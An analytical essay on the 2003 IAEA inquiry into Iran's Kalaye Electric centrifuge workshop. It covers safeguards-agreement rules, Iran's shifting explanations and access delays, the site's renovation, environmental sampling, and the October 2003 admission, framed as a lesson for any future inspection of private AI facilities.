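# Commercial cover at undeclared nuclear sites: Iran's Kalaye Electric Company and the inspection of private AI facilities

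## What Iran had to declare in 2003 and what inspectors could demand

The Kalaye Electric Company ran a workshop in Tehran where Iran secretly tested uranium centrifuges between 1999 and 2002. When international inspectors asked to see the workshop in February 2003, Iran said it was a watch factory that also made a few centrifuge components, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* (2005). Iran did not let the inspectors take samples there until August. The samples contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared, and in October Iran admitted the tests.

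The inspectors worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency), which checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept such checks, and the Agency had inspected Iranian sites since the mid-1970s. Its legal position at Kalaye was weak. It wanted to enter a building that Iran said held no nuclear material, it had only press reports and exiles' claims to the contrary, and its agreement with Iran gave it few ways to find out more. No inspectorate for private AI facilities is known to exist. If states created one, its inspectors would face a similar problem, and the companies would often have real trade secrets to protect.

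### Enrichment and the centrifuge

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on, and enrichment raises that share. The Foreign Secretary's preface to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2005) puts low enriched reactor fuel at typically 3–5%, high enriched uranium (HEU) at 20% or more, and weapons material at generally over 90%. Anything enriched but under 20% is low enriched uranium (LEU). The same technology can produce all of these, so even a lawful civilian enrichment programme worries other governments.

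A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Operators first turn the uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when gently heated, and feed it into a thin-walled cylinder, the rotor, which turns at very high speed. Molecules containing uranium-238 crowd towards the wall because they are slightly heavier, by less than 1%, so the gas nearer the middle becomes a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators link many into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next. At Natanz, south of Tehran, Iran was building enrichment plants and planned about 1,000 machines for a pilot plant and over 50,000 for a commercial one. At Kalaye, by comparison, Iran says it fed UF6 into at most 19 machines and reached 1.2% uranium-235.

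An enrichment programme needs rotors, casings and bearings long before it needs uranium. A precision engineering workshop can make these parts for years without any nuclear material on site. Iran's agreement with the Agency treated this stage very differently from the later stage, when uranium is introduced.

### What the safeguards agreement required

Iran's safeguards agreement, the treaty that sets out what Iran must declare and what the IAEA may inspect, came into force on 15 May 1974. Nearly every duty in it concerns where nuclear material is, how much there is, and what happens to it (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency*, 1974).

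Iran therefore had to report its uranium. Under Article 34(c), uranium pure enough for enrichment comes under the full set of procedures as soon as it enters the country, and Article 63 gives the state thirty days from the end of the month to report each change in its stock. In 1991 Iran imported natural uranium in three chemical forms, including about 1,000 kg of UF6, and reported none of it. It acknowledged the import only in February 2003, after the supplier state had confirmed it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report of 6 June to its Board of Governors, records Iran's defence that the amount fell below one "effective kilogram". That unit weights uranium by its enrichment. One effective kilogram of natural uranium is ten tonnes, and the whole 1991 import came to 0.13 effective kilograms. The Agency replied that the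 threshold governs only whether a state must announce an import in advance. The text clearly supports the Agency, because Article 34(c) contains no threshold.

Iran also had to declare its nuclear facilities and supply design information about each one, covering its purpose, capacity, address and layout, and the path of nuclear material through it. Article 98 defines a facility as either a plant of a listed type, such as an "isotope separation plant", or any location that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. For smaller users, Article 49 requires essentially just an address and a general description of how the material is used and accounted for.

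The workshop at Kalaye could qualify as a facility only under the list of plant types, which sets no minimum size. Iran eventually said that the tests there had used 1.9 kg of UF6, which contains about 1.3 kg of uranium, or 0.00013 effective kilograms. The threshold for qualifying by weight is nearly eight thousand times that amount.

The rules were also weak on timing. Until 26 February 2003, Iran's detailed arrangements with the Agency required design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material entered a new facility. Under such a rule, a state could lawfully spend years building an enrichment plant before announcing it. In 1992 the Agency's Board had asked for a stricter rule, which required states to inform the Agency as soon as they decided to build, but Iran accepted it only after the Natanz plants had come to light.

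### The component workshop gap

In February 2003 Iranian officials told the IAEA that the Kalaye workshop had made centrifuge components. They denied using nuclear material there or in centrifuge work anywhere else in Iran. If that was true, Iran had broken no rule at Kalaye. The IAEA acknowledged in June that a workshop making centrifuge components was "not a nuclear facility required to be declared" under the agreement. Iran also did not have to declare the heavy water plant it was building at Arak, because heavy water, though useful in reactors, is not nuclear material.

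By November the Agency had Iran's admission and could apply the rules on what a state must declare. In another report under the same title, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2003), the Agency reasoned that Iran should have declared Kalaye because the equipment there had been suitable for separating isotopes on a pilot scale, and an isotope separation plant is a facility. Iran had also failed to report the UF6 it used and the enriched and depleted uranium it produced.

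This argument treats the workshop as a facility because of its equipment and what that equipment could do, not because of the gas alone. But the gas determined when Iran had to submit design information. Under the 180-day rule, the deadline was 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and Iran first put UF6 into a machine in 1999. If Iran had assembled the same machines and never fed them UF6, no deadline would have fallen due.

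For an inspector, the arrangement is nearly circular. A small quantity of gas inside a machine made the difference between a lawful parts workshop and an illegal enrichment plant, and the Agency could establish whether the gas had been there only by going in and taking samples. But its right to go in depended on whether there was nuclear material. Iran's denial was therefore both a factual claim and its basis for treating a visit as a favour.

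### Three ways into an undeclared site

Under Article 76, routine inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared places, and ad hoc inspectors only to places where the state has reported nuclear material or earlier inspections have found it. Neither kind of inspection covered Kalaye, so the Agency needed Iran's voluntary cooperation, a special inspection, or a further treaty to enter.

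The Agency relied on Iran's goodwill. In September 2002 Iran's vice president, Reza Aghazadeh, had told the Agency's General Conference that his government was seriously committed to "complete transparency" about its nuclear activities. Citing Iran's "stated policy of transparency", the Agency asked to visit the site and take environmental samples, which means wiping surfaces and analysing the dust for particles of nuclear material. It asked again in July on the same basis, and Iran again refused sampling, according to the August report in the series, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). A voluntary visit has no deadline and the host sets its terms, so Iran could open part of the site first, then the rest, and delay sampling even longer.

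A site's legal status mattered to what inspectors could do there. Between March and June 2003, while Iran was refusing to allow sampling at Kalaye, the Agency was taking samples with the same technique at the Natanz pilot plant as standard practice. The difference was that Iran had declared Natanz, and at a declared plant the Agency had a recognised role before nuclear material arrived.

The Agency could have sought a special inspection under the safeguards agreement itself. Article 73 permits one when the Agency considers the information it has from the state, including the state's explanations, "not adequate" for its task. By August that condition looked easy to meet, because the Agency's centrifuge experts had concluded that nobody could have developed the Natanz machines without testing them on UF6, and Iran was still denying any such test. The procedure was more difficult. Under Article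 77 the two sides must first consult, and the Agency then obtains access to additional places "in agreement with the Government of Iran". If they disagree, the question can go to the Board, or to a tribunal of three arbitrators whose decisions bind both sides. If an arbitrator is still missing after thirty days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The same applies if the tribunal still has no chair after another thirty days.

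In urgent cases, the Board could call on Iran under Article 18 to act without delay, whatever stage a dispute had reached. If Iran still refused, the Board could find under Article 19 that the Agency was unable to verify that there had been no diversion, and report the matter to the UN Security Council, as the Agency's statute provides. These steps could put real pressure on the government, but they did not themselves get inspectors into a site. Any inspection that followed would also have come as little surprise, because the consultations would have given Iran notice.

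The Agency mentioned no request for a special inspection in its June and August reports, and did not explain why it had not made one. It may have preferred to ask for voluntary access because this avoided an argument over whether the workshop fell under the agreement at all, and because Iran had already publicly promised openness. But it also meant that Iran could refuse without breaching any duty to give access. In June the Board took note of the Director General's call for sampling at Kalaye and said it expected Iran to grant all necessary access, but did not order it to do so.

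The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states may sign, would have changed Iran's obligations most. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) is its standard text and covers the industry around nuclear material as well as the material itself. The *List of Activities Referred to in Article 2.a.(iv) of the Protocol* (1998), an annex of activities a state must declare, begins with the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes and the assembly of gas centrifuges. With a Protocol in force, Iran would have had to declare Kalaye as a centrifuge workshop even if no uranium had ever been brought there, and leaving it out would itself have been a violation.

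The Protocol also gives the Agency "complementary access", normally on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors may ask to take environmental samples at a place they name, whether or not the state has declared it. They must usually give the state a chance to explain first, but may skip that step if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for example because the site might be renovated in the meantime. The state may, however, ask for arrangements that protect trade secrets, and if it cannot provide access, it may offer samples from nearby or another way to answer the question.

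None of this bound Iran when the Agency first asked about Kalaye. On 24 August 2003, about two weeks after the inspectors had taken their samples, Iran said it was ready to negotiate a Protocol, and it signed one on 18 December. More than a year after the sampling, Iran had not ratified the Protocol, though the Agency reported that Iran was acting as if it were in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), UN Security Council resolutions between 2006 and 2010 required ratification, and Iran did not comply with most of their demands.

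Iran said it refused because such visits and sampling became obligatory only under a Protocol. This was correct for an ordinary request to see a component workshop, but not in every case. The special inspection clauses could have obliged Iran to allow them without a Protocol, if the Agency and its Board had been willing to use those clauses.

### What a place is, and what a visit would leak

A cover claim is a false statement of what a site is or does, made so that inspectors will look no further. The obvious example is the description of Kalaye as a watch factory, though the evidence that Iran made this claim is second-hand. The Institute for Science and International Security attributes the description to Iran, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* said in November 2003 that the site "had been identified as a watch factory", without naming who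 had done so. The Agency's 2003 accounts of Kalaye do not mention watches, but they do record a claim that the workshop made components and never handled uranium. This claim mattered more in law because it put Kalaye just within what the rules permitted.

An operator who claims commercial sensitivity is saying that an inspection would expose confidential information, such as a manufacturing process or a customer's data. Whether that claim is true does not show whether the operator is hiding a violation. A factory with a valuable process may also be the site of a violation, and operators with no violation to hide may exaggerate their secrets out of habit.

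Closer inspection is the right response to a cover claim, because inspectors can test it against physical facts: who owns the site, what machines stand there, how much material has gone missing elsewhere, and what is in the dust. With a sensitivity claim, closer inspection may cause the harm the owner fears, so the inspector has to ask whether the secret is real and whether a narrower procedure could answer the question without exposing it. The 1974 agreement already had such procedures. Under Article 8(c), Iran could have the Agency read particularly sensitive design information on Iranian premises instead of sending copies to Vienna. Article 46 let Iran request a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors could measure what went in and what came out.

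The Agency's 2003 reports record no claim by Iran that Kalaye held trade secrets. Iran's main objection was legal and partly sound. Yet the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), which reviewed the whole case, listed the denial of access and the refusal of sampling among steps "intended to conceal" the enrichment programme. On that reading, the objection was a pretext meant to prevent discovery, even though much of it was true.

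## What Iran said about the Kalaye workshop and how access was delayed

Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, lists the Kalaye Electric Company as a state-owned company under the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), which runs the nuclear programme. The head of the AEOI in 2003 was Reza Aghazadeh, the vice president who had promised the IAEA "complete transparency". So when the IAEA asked to see the workshop, it was asking the owner, and there was no private firm whose business a visit might have disturbed.

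Iran told the Agency in August 2003 that it had done its centrifuge work mainly at the AEOI's premises in Tehran until 1997, then concentrated it at the Kalaye Electric Company until 2002, and then moved it to Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security places the earlier work at the Tehran Nuclear Research Center, where the Agency already inspected a reactor. Whatever the motive, the move to Kalaye took the work from a site inspectors knew to one they had no reason to visit.

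The name "Kalaye Electric", which means "electric goods", helped a little to hide the site's purpose. The Institute infers that Iran chose it as a disguise, which may be right, but many legitimate firms have equally dull names. The setting was ordinary too. A satellite image from January 2005 shows a walled plot with two large workshops and some smaller buildings, next to a building with "Chemi Daroo" written in Farsi on its roof.

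### How the site became known

The company's name became public before the workshop did. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington about secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak, according to *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012). In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, the NCRI's spokesman named "Kala-Electric" as a front company that the AEOI had set up to give the Natanz project better cover, and gave the address of its Tehran office. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003) dates this claim to the August disclosures. At that point the NCRI described the company as handling business for Natanz and did not say that centrifuges were tested there.

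The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) described the workshop six months later, at another press conference in Washington on 20 February 2003, the day before the Agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, arrived in Iran. In *Iran's Clandestine Nuclear Projects* (2003), the NCRI said that Iran was testing centrifuges under the cover of this company at kilometre 2.5 of the Ab-Ali highway in Tehran, next to "Kemi Daroo". Reuters' *USA* (2003), a script for television footage of the event, mistakenly placed the site in the town of Ab-Ali, about 18 miles east of the capital. The Institute for Science and International Security later used the sign on the neighbouring roof to confirm the address the exiles had given.

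The NCRI was a hostile source, and Reuters noted its close links to the Mujahideen Khalq, an armed group then based in Iraq. In the same statement, the NCRI claimed without evidence that Iran had bought four nuclear warheads from Kazakhstan in the early 1990s but had been unable to bring them home. Inspectors could not have treated the statement as proof, but it included an address they could ask to visit.

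### Requests and answers, February to August 2003

The Agency raised Kalaye during its February talks in Iran, citing "information in open sources" about possible enrichment there. Nearly everything known about the exchanges that followed comes from the Agency's reports of June, August and November 2003.

| Date (2003) | What the Agency asked for | What Iran did | Reason Iran gave |
|---|---|---|---|
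| February | A visit and environmental samples | Declined both | Obligatory only with an Additional Protocol in force |
| March | Access to the workshop | Opened limited parts and kept one building shut | The building was a store and no keys were available |
| May | A visit and samples, requested again on 5 May | Opened the whole workshop but allowed no samples | None recorded |
| Early June | Samples | Offered to consider them during an expert visit on 7–11 June, but still had not allowed them in July | None recorded |
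| 10–13 July | Samples | Refused for the time being | It needed time to propose a "comprehensive solution" on enrichment |
| 23–25 July | Samples, as part of the next mission | Proposed a timetable, then received the mission | None recorded |
| 9–12 August | Samples | Allowed them | Not applicable |

In February, Iran admitted to centrifuge parts at the workshop but not to uranium. That admission would have explained machine tools or rotor parts if inspectors had found any. Iran said it had developed the centrifuges without uranium and had done all its testing through simulation studies.

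Iran's refusal of an uninvited visit to the workshop, and the legal reason it gave, were consistent with its public position on inspections across its nuclear programme. Dawn's *Iran refuses to allow nuclear inspections* (2003) reported that, at a joint press conference with ElBaradei on 22 February, Iran declined to accept snap inspections anywhere in the programme, though Aghazadeh said the door was open to further discussion.

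The reason Iran gave in March was much weaker. It had now let inspectors into part of the site, so it was no longer relying on the principle that it owed them no visit. It kept one building closed, saying that the building was used for storage and nobody had the keys. A missing key can explain a delay of a few hours, or perhaps a day, but not why the Agency did not see the whole workshop until May, particularly when the owner was the state's own atomic energy organisation.

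A few weeks earlier, the NCRI had predicted a similar tactic at Natanz. Its February statement claimed that Iran had disguised a test building there as one of several warehouses, and would lock the doors during an inspection and call it a warehouse. The inspectors therefore had some warning of the tactic, though the resemblance does not prove that the exiles knew of a plan for Kalaye, because a locked storeroom is an obvious excuse.

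Few people outside the Agency knew about the locked building at the time. In June the Agency told its Board only that Iran had given access "to limited parts of the location in March". It did not describe the refusal and the missing keys until November. The Los Angeles Times reported that month that inspectors had been "refused access" on their first visit, which is an overstatement, since they got into the site but not into every building.

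On 5 May ElBaradei repeated the request for a visit and samples to Aghazadeh in person. That month Aghazadeh told foreign diplomats in Vienna that Iran had used no nuclear material in its centrifuge tests. Iran then opened the entire workshop, but a visit could now reveal much less than it could have a year earlier because, as Iran later told the Agency, it had dismantled the test facility at the end of 2002. Inspectors could look into every room and still not learn whether uranium had been there. Samples could have shown this, but Iran still refused to let inspectors take them.

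Iran had more reason to fear sampling after 11 June, when the Agency gave it results from Natanz showing particles of undeclared highly enriched uranium. On 9 July President Mohammad Khatami assured ElBaradei that Iran was ready to cooperate fully. In technical talks that began the next day, Iranian officials refused to allow sampling at Kalaye, would not discuss what the Agency's centrifuge experts had found, and turned down visits to two other sites. They said Iran wanted to propose a solution to all the enrichment questions together and that this would take time. Iran was now asking for a delay, and the Agency recorded no legal objection from these talks.

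The delay ended quickly once Iran decided to end it. On 23 July the AEOI's vice president for nuclear safety and safeguards proposed a timetable for settling urgent issues by 15 August. Two days later the Agency replied that it would send a team on the understanding that the team would take samples at Kalaye. The mission began on 9 August, about fifteen days after the reply and some 24 weeks after the February talks, and for most of those weeks nothing practical had prevented sampling.

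The reason Iran gave way in late July is less clear. The Board had called for cooperation in June and was due to meet again in September, so political pressure is one plausible explanation. Another is that work inside the building was far enough along for Iran to feel safe. MideastWeb's *Did Iran launch a crash nuclear weapon program?* (2004), a commentary written from the Agency's reports, suggests that the delays reflected an internal argument over how much to admit, an attempt to gain time to clean the site, or both. The public evidence is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. An internal argument would explain the shifting answers well, since officials who did not yet know what their government would admit had good reason to put inspectors off.

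Iran also changed its description of the workshop. In February it said that the workshop had made components and that rotor tests had taken place at a university and at AEOI premises. In August it said it had assembled and tested whole centrifuges at Kalaye from 1997 to 2002, though without putting any gas into them. Officials had called one building a store in March, and in August they described the workshop as a former store that was becoming a laboratory. Some of these accounts could be true of different years. But Iran's August account put the testing at the site where it had previously admitted only to making parts, and Iran gave that account before the Agency had any sample results from the site.

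### The alteration of the premises

When the inspectors returned in August, they noticed "considerable modification of the premises". In its August report, the Agency said the changes were made after its first visit in March. In November it said they were made after the visits in March and May, which implies that at least some of the work was done after inspectors had seen the whole workshop. The Los Angeles Times reported that walls were gone and that fresh paint covered significant parts of the complex. The Institute for Science and International Security says that Iran removed equipment and moved internal walls. It also cites a media report that US satellite images showed equipment leaving the site before the Agency got in.

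Iran said that it was turning the workshop from a store into a laboratory for non-destructive analysis, that is, examining materials without consuming or damaging the sample. According to the Los Angeles Times, it called the changes normal renovations. This explanation is somewhat plausible. By Iran's account, the centrifuge research had moved to Natanz in 2002, which would have freed space for the AEOI, and a new laboratory would need new partitions and paint.

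The timing makes it hard to accept this explanation as complete. The Agency had been asking since February to take swipe samples in the building. If Iran had never used uranium there, samples taken before the work began would have been its best evidence, and it could have rebuilt freely once the inspectors had them. Rebuilding first damaged that evidence. The builders and the officials who dealt with the Agency may have failed to coordinate, but both worked for the same state, and ElBaradei had personally discussed the site with the head of the AEOI.

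In August the Agency warned that the changes might affect the accuracy of its sampling and its ability to check what Iran had done there, but at first it reported Iran's explanation without calling it false. In February 2004 the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure* went further, describing the construction as "apparently to conceal its nuclear activities". The samples still contained enriched uranium, so any attempt to remove every trace had failed.

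Sources also disagree about when Iran dismantled the centrifuges. Iran says it did so at the end of 2002, after the exiles had named the company but before the Agency asked about the workshop. This was also during the delay to ElBaradei's visit, which the two sides had first planned for October 2002 but which took place in February 2003. Iran Watch puts the dismantling in the spring of 2003, after the Agency had made its request. If Iran Watch is right, some of the equipment may still have been on the site when inspectors reached the locked building in March, though we can't tell from either date what the building contained.

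### Where the watch factory came from

The earliest good source for the watch-factory description is the NCRI's statement of 20 February 2003, which claims that the site "has been registered as a watch making factory". Soona Samsami, the group's US representative, used the same words to reporters, and Baragona (2003) quoted her for Voice of America. Her claim was about how the company appeared on paper, not what Iran had told inspectors, and the Agency's talks about Kalaye had not yet taken place.

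Within a month, on 19 March, Digges (2003) reported for the environmental group Bellona on allegations by US intelligence and the Iranian exiles about a facility "that Teheran has reported is a watch factory". This appears to be the earliest account to attribute the description to the Iranian government. Digges did not name an official or say whom Iran had told, and IAEA spokesmen would not discuss the allegations with the press. He may have had separate information or turned a claim about company registration into a claim about what Tehran said.

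Later writers did not settle the matter. In March 2004, MideastWeb, which otherwise followed the Agency's reports closely, credited the phrase only to "some news reports". A 2005 account by the Institute for Science and International Security says Iran gave this description directly to the Agency, but cites no source for it. Iran Watch goes back to the more cautious wording that the company "was reportedly registered" as a watchmaker.

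The only named person on record using the phrase in 2003 is Samsami, an opponent of the Iranian government who was speaking to journalists. Iranian officials may well have said something similar to inspectors. A remark made in a meeting need not appear in a formal report to the Board, and the Institute's version fits the component work that Iran admitted. But no account identifies the official who said it or the inspector who heard it. It is safer to say that exiles reported a false registration and that later accounts attributed the same description to Iran.

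The description may also have been true at one time. Readers commenting on Moon of Alabama's blog post *A "False Wall In A Tehran Clock Factory"* (2012) quoted later press and research accounts that call the site a former clock factory. According to one of these accounts, the AEOI acquired it in the 1990s. Second-hand quotations in a comment thread are weak evidence. If they are correct, though, the AEOI could have bought a real watchmaker and left its registration unchanged, and anyone who looked into the firm's past would have found a genuine manufacturing business.

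Registering Kalaye as a watchmaker could mislead suppliers, neighbours and anyone reading a company register. By the time inspectors were asking about Kalaye, the exiles had already exposed that part of the cover, and Iran had conceded the link to centrifuges. The Agency's delays after February came instead from Iran's denial that it had used uranium there and its refusal to let anyone test that denial.

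### How good Iran's legal defence was

Iran had a respectable argument for its first refusal. The Agency accepted much of it, agreeing that Iran need not declare a workshop that only made components and asking for access as a gesture of goodwill. When the Agency listed Iran's failures in June, it named unreported uranium, undeclared facilities and late information about waste and design, but not the refusal at Kalaye. If Iran believed its own description of the workshop, it could reasonably have concluded that the Agency was asking for a favour.

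The argument depended on that description being true, and Iran admitted in October that it was not. In November the Agency found that Iran had also failed on many occasions to cooperate in carrying out safeguards, "through concealment". The finding covered Iran's conduct generally and did not single out the Kalaye refusals, but it shows how the Agency's position had changed once it knew the facts. Iran had read the rules for a component workshop correctly, but Kalaye had been more than that, and Iran's officials were in a position to know this when they made the argument.

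The defence also explains less of the delay than it first appears to, though it does explain the refusal in February. It would have justified opening only part of the site in March, since a state that owes no visit may limit one, but Iran said instead that it had no keys. It could also have justified the refusal in July, but Iran asked for time. Iran may have thought the legal point too obvious to repeat, or the Agency may have left it out of its summary. Repeating it would also have been awkward for a government that was promising full transparency and telling the Agency that it looked favourably on an Additional Protocol.

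None of Iran's recorded reasons for delaying access was commercial, and the Agency's reports mention no request from Iran that inspectors keep to certain routes or avoid looking at covered equipment. Iranian officials told the Agency's leaders that sanctions had forced them to buy even peaceful nuclear technology in secret, so a close look at the workshop might have exposed their foreign suppliers as well as the uranium. But the Agency did not record Iran citing this risk as a reason to keep inspectors out of Kalaye, so nobody had to work out whether a more limited inspection could have protected the suppliers and still tested for uranium.

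The Kalaye case is therefore direct evidence about false identity and delay, but only indirect evidence about confidentiality. Iran used a partly sound objection to postpone the one test that could expose its violation, and altered the building in the meantime. A company could do the same with a real trade secret, but inspectors would also have to protect that secret while looking for a violation, which the Agency never had to do in Tehran.

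## What the samples and other physical evidence showed

By the time inspectors wiped surfaces at Kalaye in August 2003, the centrifuges were gone and Iran had rebuilt part of the site. The dust they collected still contained enriched uranium. About ten weeks later, Iran gave up its denials. The Agency took years to find out where the uranium had come from, and most of the highly enriched uranium was probably unrelated to the tests Iran was hiding.

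### How inspectors find uranium in dust

Uranium is very hard to handle without losing a little. When UF6 escapes from a pipe or valve, it reacts with moisture in the air to form fine solid particles, which drift and settle. Inspectors therefore wipe places where dust collects and cleaners rarely reach, such as ledges, the tops of ducts, floor joints and the frames of heavy machines. At Natanz they also sampled the plant's chemical traps, which catch leftover uranium gas before the pumps release air from the system.

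Inspectors must not bring uranium to the site. Someone who visited an enrichment plant last week could carry enough on a sleeve to contaminate a sample. Inspectors therefore use sealed kits, packed in a clean room, that contain cotton cloths, new gloves and plastic bags. They change gloves between spots and double-bag each cloth immediately. They may also seal a cloth that has touched nothing at the site. Any uranium on that cloth probably came from the kit or the inspector. Several cloths from the same spot let different laboratories check one another's results. The Agency has its own laboratory near Vienna and shares samples with a network of laboratories in member states, under code numbers that do not reveal the country they came from.

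The simplest analysis is to dissolve everything on a cloth and measure the uranium in the solution. This gives only an average. Ordinary dust contains some natural uranium, so a few highly enriched particles may hardly change the result.

Analysts therefore also look for single particles. In one method, they spread the dust on a plastic film and expose it to neutrons in a reactor. The neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in the plastic that are visible under a microscope. A particle with many tracks for its size is probably highly enriched. The analyst lifts it out with a fine needle and vaporises it in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass and counts them. In another method, a beam of ions scans the dust and knocks charged atoms off each particle straight into a mass spectrometer.

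A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs a few trillionths of a gram, but it contains around ten billion uranium atoms, enough to measure its enrichment. Rarer isotopes also help to identify its source. Uranium-236, for example, forms in reactors and is almost absent from natural uranium, so a particle with a noticeable amount of it probably began as recycled reactor fuel. Two plants that enrich uranium to the same level can leave particles with different amounts of uranium-236, which helps analysts tell the plants apart.

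Getting results from samples takes weeks at best. The inspectors' visit ended on 12 August 2003, and the IAEA gave Iran the Kalaye results on 16 September, which was quick. When inspectors sampled Iran's component workshops in January 2004, Iran did not get the results until 27 April, according to the IAEA.

Repainting a wall traps particles under the new coat, and replacing a partition or removing a machine takes away the particles on it. But builders also stir up dust that settles in other rooms, and painters rarely reach the inside of a duct or a crack in the floor. An enriched uranium particle in a renovated room is still good evidence that enriched uranium was once there, but a clean result is very weak evidence that it wasn't.

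Renovation can destroy other evidence more thoroughly. In November 2004 the IAEA complained that it had been unable to see or sample the Kalaye equipment in place. A swipe from a feed pipe still attached to a centrifuge would have shown whether gas had passed through it far more directly than dust from an empty room could. Dust can show what kind of uranium was in a building, but rarely who enriched it or where.

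### Natanz, the missing gas and the experts' judgement

By August 2003 the Agency already had three reasons to doubt Iran's claim that it had never used uranium in its centrifuge work.

The Agency had begun sampling the pilot plant at Natanz in March, to record its condition before any uranium arrived. Iran first fed UF6 into a centrifuge there on 25 June, so the earlier samples should have contained no enriched uranium. Instead, the chemical traps contained HEU particles. Later samples contained at least two more types of HEU, as well as LEU and natural uranium, and the results differed between centrifuge casings.

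In August Iran said that the HEU must have come in on imported centrifuge parts. This explanation later held up fairly well, but it required Iran to abandon its February account of a home-grown programme, begun in 1997 and based on published sources. Iran now told the Agency that it had decided to enrich uranium in 1985 and had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. The IAEA reported in November that Iran had also obtained about 2,000 components from abroad.

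The second reason for doubt was that in March, inspectors checking the UF6 Iran had imported in 1991 found 1.9 kg missing from two small cylinders. According to the IAEA, Iran blamed leaking valves and evaporation, saying the cylinders had been stored where summer temperatures reached 55°C. At the request of Iran's atomic energy organisation, the IAEA took samples from the storage area, a room under the roof of the Tehran Research Reactor, and found traces of UF6.

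The Agency still rejected the explanation on technical grounds, and rightly so. In October Iran admitted that the 1.9 kg had gone into centrifuges at Kalaye. In February 2004 it offered a new explanation for the traces under the roof, suggesting that bottles of UF6 made in Iran had leaked there in 1997 and 1998. The Agency found that implausible too, and by November 2004 it could pursue the matter only if new information appeared. It would have been a mistake to treat the uranium particles as confirmation of Iran's first explanation, even though they were found exactly where they would have been if it were true.

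The third reason came from the Agency's centrifuge specialists, who visited Iran from 7 to 11 June. They recognised the Natanz machines as an early European design and judged that Iran could not have reached that level of technology using only published information and computer simulations, without testing on UF6. Iran already had over 100 casings in place in the pilot plant by February and planned to start installing centrifuges in the commercial plant in early 2005. Iran would have taken a large risk by planning over 50,000 machines without ever having tested one with gas.

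The specialists asked Iran where it got the performance figures in its calculations, such as how much a single machine enriches the gas. Iran said it had taken them from an original sketch, backed up by theory. When the Agency asked for the original drawings, Iran produced redrawn copies in August and did not show the originals until October.

This judgement rested on how other countries had developed centrifuges, which was a weakness because a state that buys a proven design, with performance data, could perhaps skip some of the tests that the original designers needed. Iran's August story about foreign drawings made that more plausible than its February story had. The specialists considered the new information but did not change their minds. Even so, they could infer only that tests had probably happened somewhere, not in which building.

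### The Kalaye results and the October admission

According to the IAEA, the samples from Kalaye contained particles of HEU and LEU that did not match Iran's declared uranium stock. Iran gave the same explanation as it had for Natanz, that the uranium had come in on imported parts.

On 12 September, four days before the Agency presented the results, its Board had adopted a resolution giving Iran until the end of October to declare everything it had imported for enrichment, specifically including the parts it was blaming for the contamination. On 16 October Hassan Rohani, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told ElBaradei that Iran had decided to disclose its past and present nuclear activities in full. In a letter dated 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with UF6 at Kalaye and had reached an enrichment of 1.2%.

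Nobody outside the Iranian government can say how much the samples contributed to this decision. Iran was also under pressure from the Board's deadline and the Agency's other findings. But the samples weakened the claim Iran could most easily defend, that it had only made and spun parts at Kalaye and had used no uranium there.

The Agency's November report is inconsistent about the test dates. It quotes Iran's admission, in its letter, of tests with UF6 "in 1999 and 2002", which suggests two separate campaigns, but elsewhere it describes series of tests "between 1999 and 2002", which suggests work spread over several years. One summary in the report dates the start of UF6 testing to 1998, probably because Iran ran a first test that year with xenon, an inert gas. The Agency's account of November 2004 fits two campaigns better, with UF6 going into a single centrifuge in 1999 and into as many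 as 19 machines in 2002. Treating the tests as several years of work could therefore overstate how much Iran learned at Kalaye.

In early October, while Iran was preparing to confess, its officials hid the centrifuges from Kalaye by telling inspectors that all of them had been scrapped. The machines were in storage elsewhere in Tehran, and Iran showed them to the inspectors at Natanz on 30 and 31 October. The IAEA later identified the storage site as Pars Trash, a subsidiary of the Kalaye Electric Company.

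In the same February 2004 account, the Agency said the equipment was dismantled in the spring of 2003, as Iran Watch does, rather than at the end of 2002, as Iran had claimed. The centrifuges may therefore still have been at Kalaye when Iran denied inspectors access to the workshop in February 2003.

In its November report, the Agency wrote that Iran's "policy of concealment continued until last month". But it said it had so far found no evidence that the undeclared work was connected to a weapons programme, and that because of the past concealment it would need some time before it could conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

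### What the particles proved and what Iran's admission proved

The Kalaye particles proved that Iran's account was incomplete. Wherever the uranium came from, it included kinds that Iran had never declared, and it had been in the building, at least as dust. The Agency cautiously wrote that the particles at Kalaye and Natanz indicated the "possible presence in Iran" of undeclared nuclear material.

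The particles did not prove that anyone had fed UF6 into a centrifuge at Kalaye. A used rotor from abroad could have left the same particles there without any gas entering the building. In its 2004 summaries of the sampling, the Agency did not link any of the particles to the tests Iran had admitted. The missing gas and the specialists' judgement were more direct evidence of testing, but did not show where it had happened. Together, the evidence made Iran's denial very hard to believe, because Iran needed a leak, an unusually successful simulation and contaminated imported parts to explain it all.

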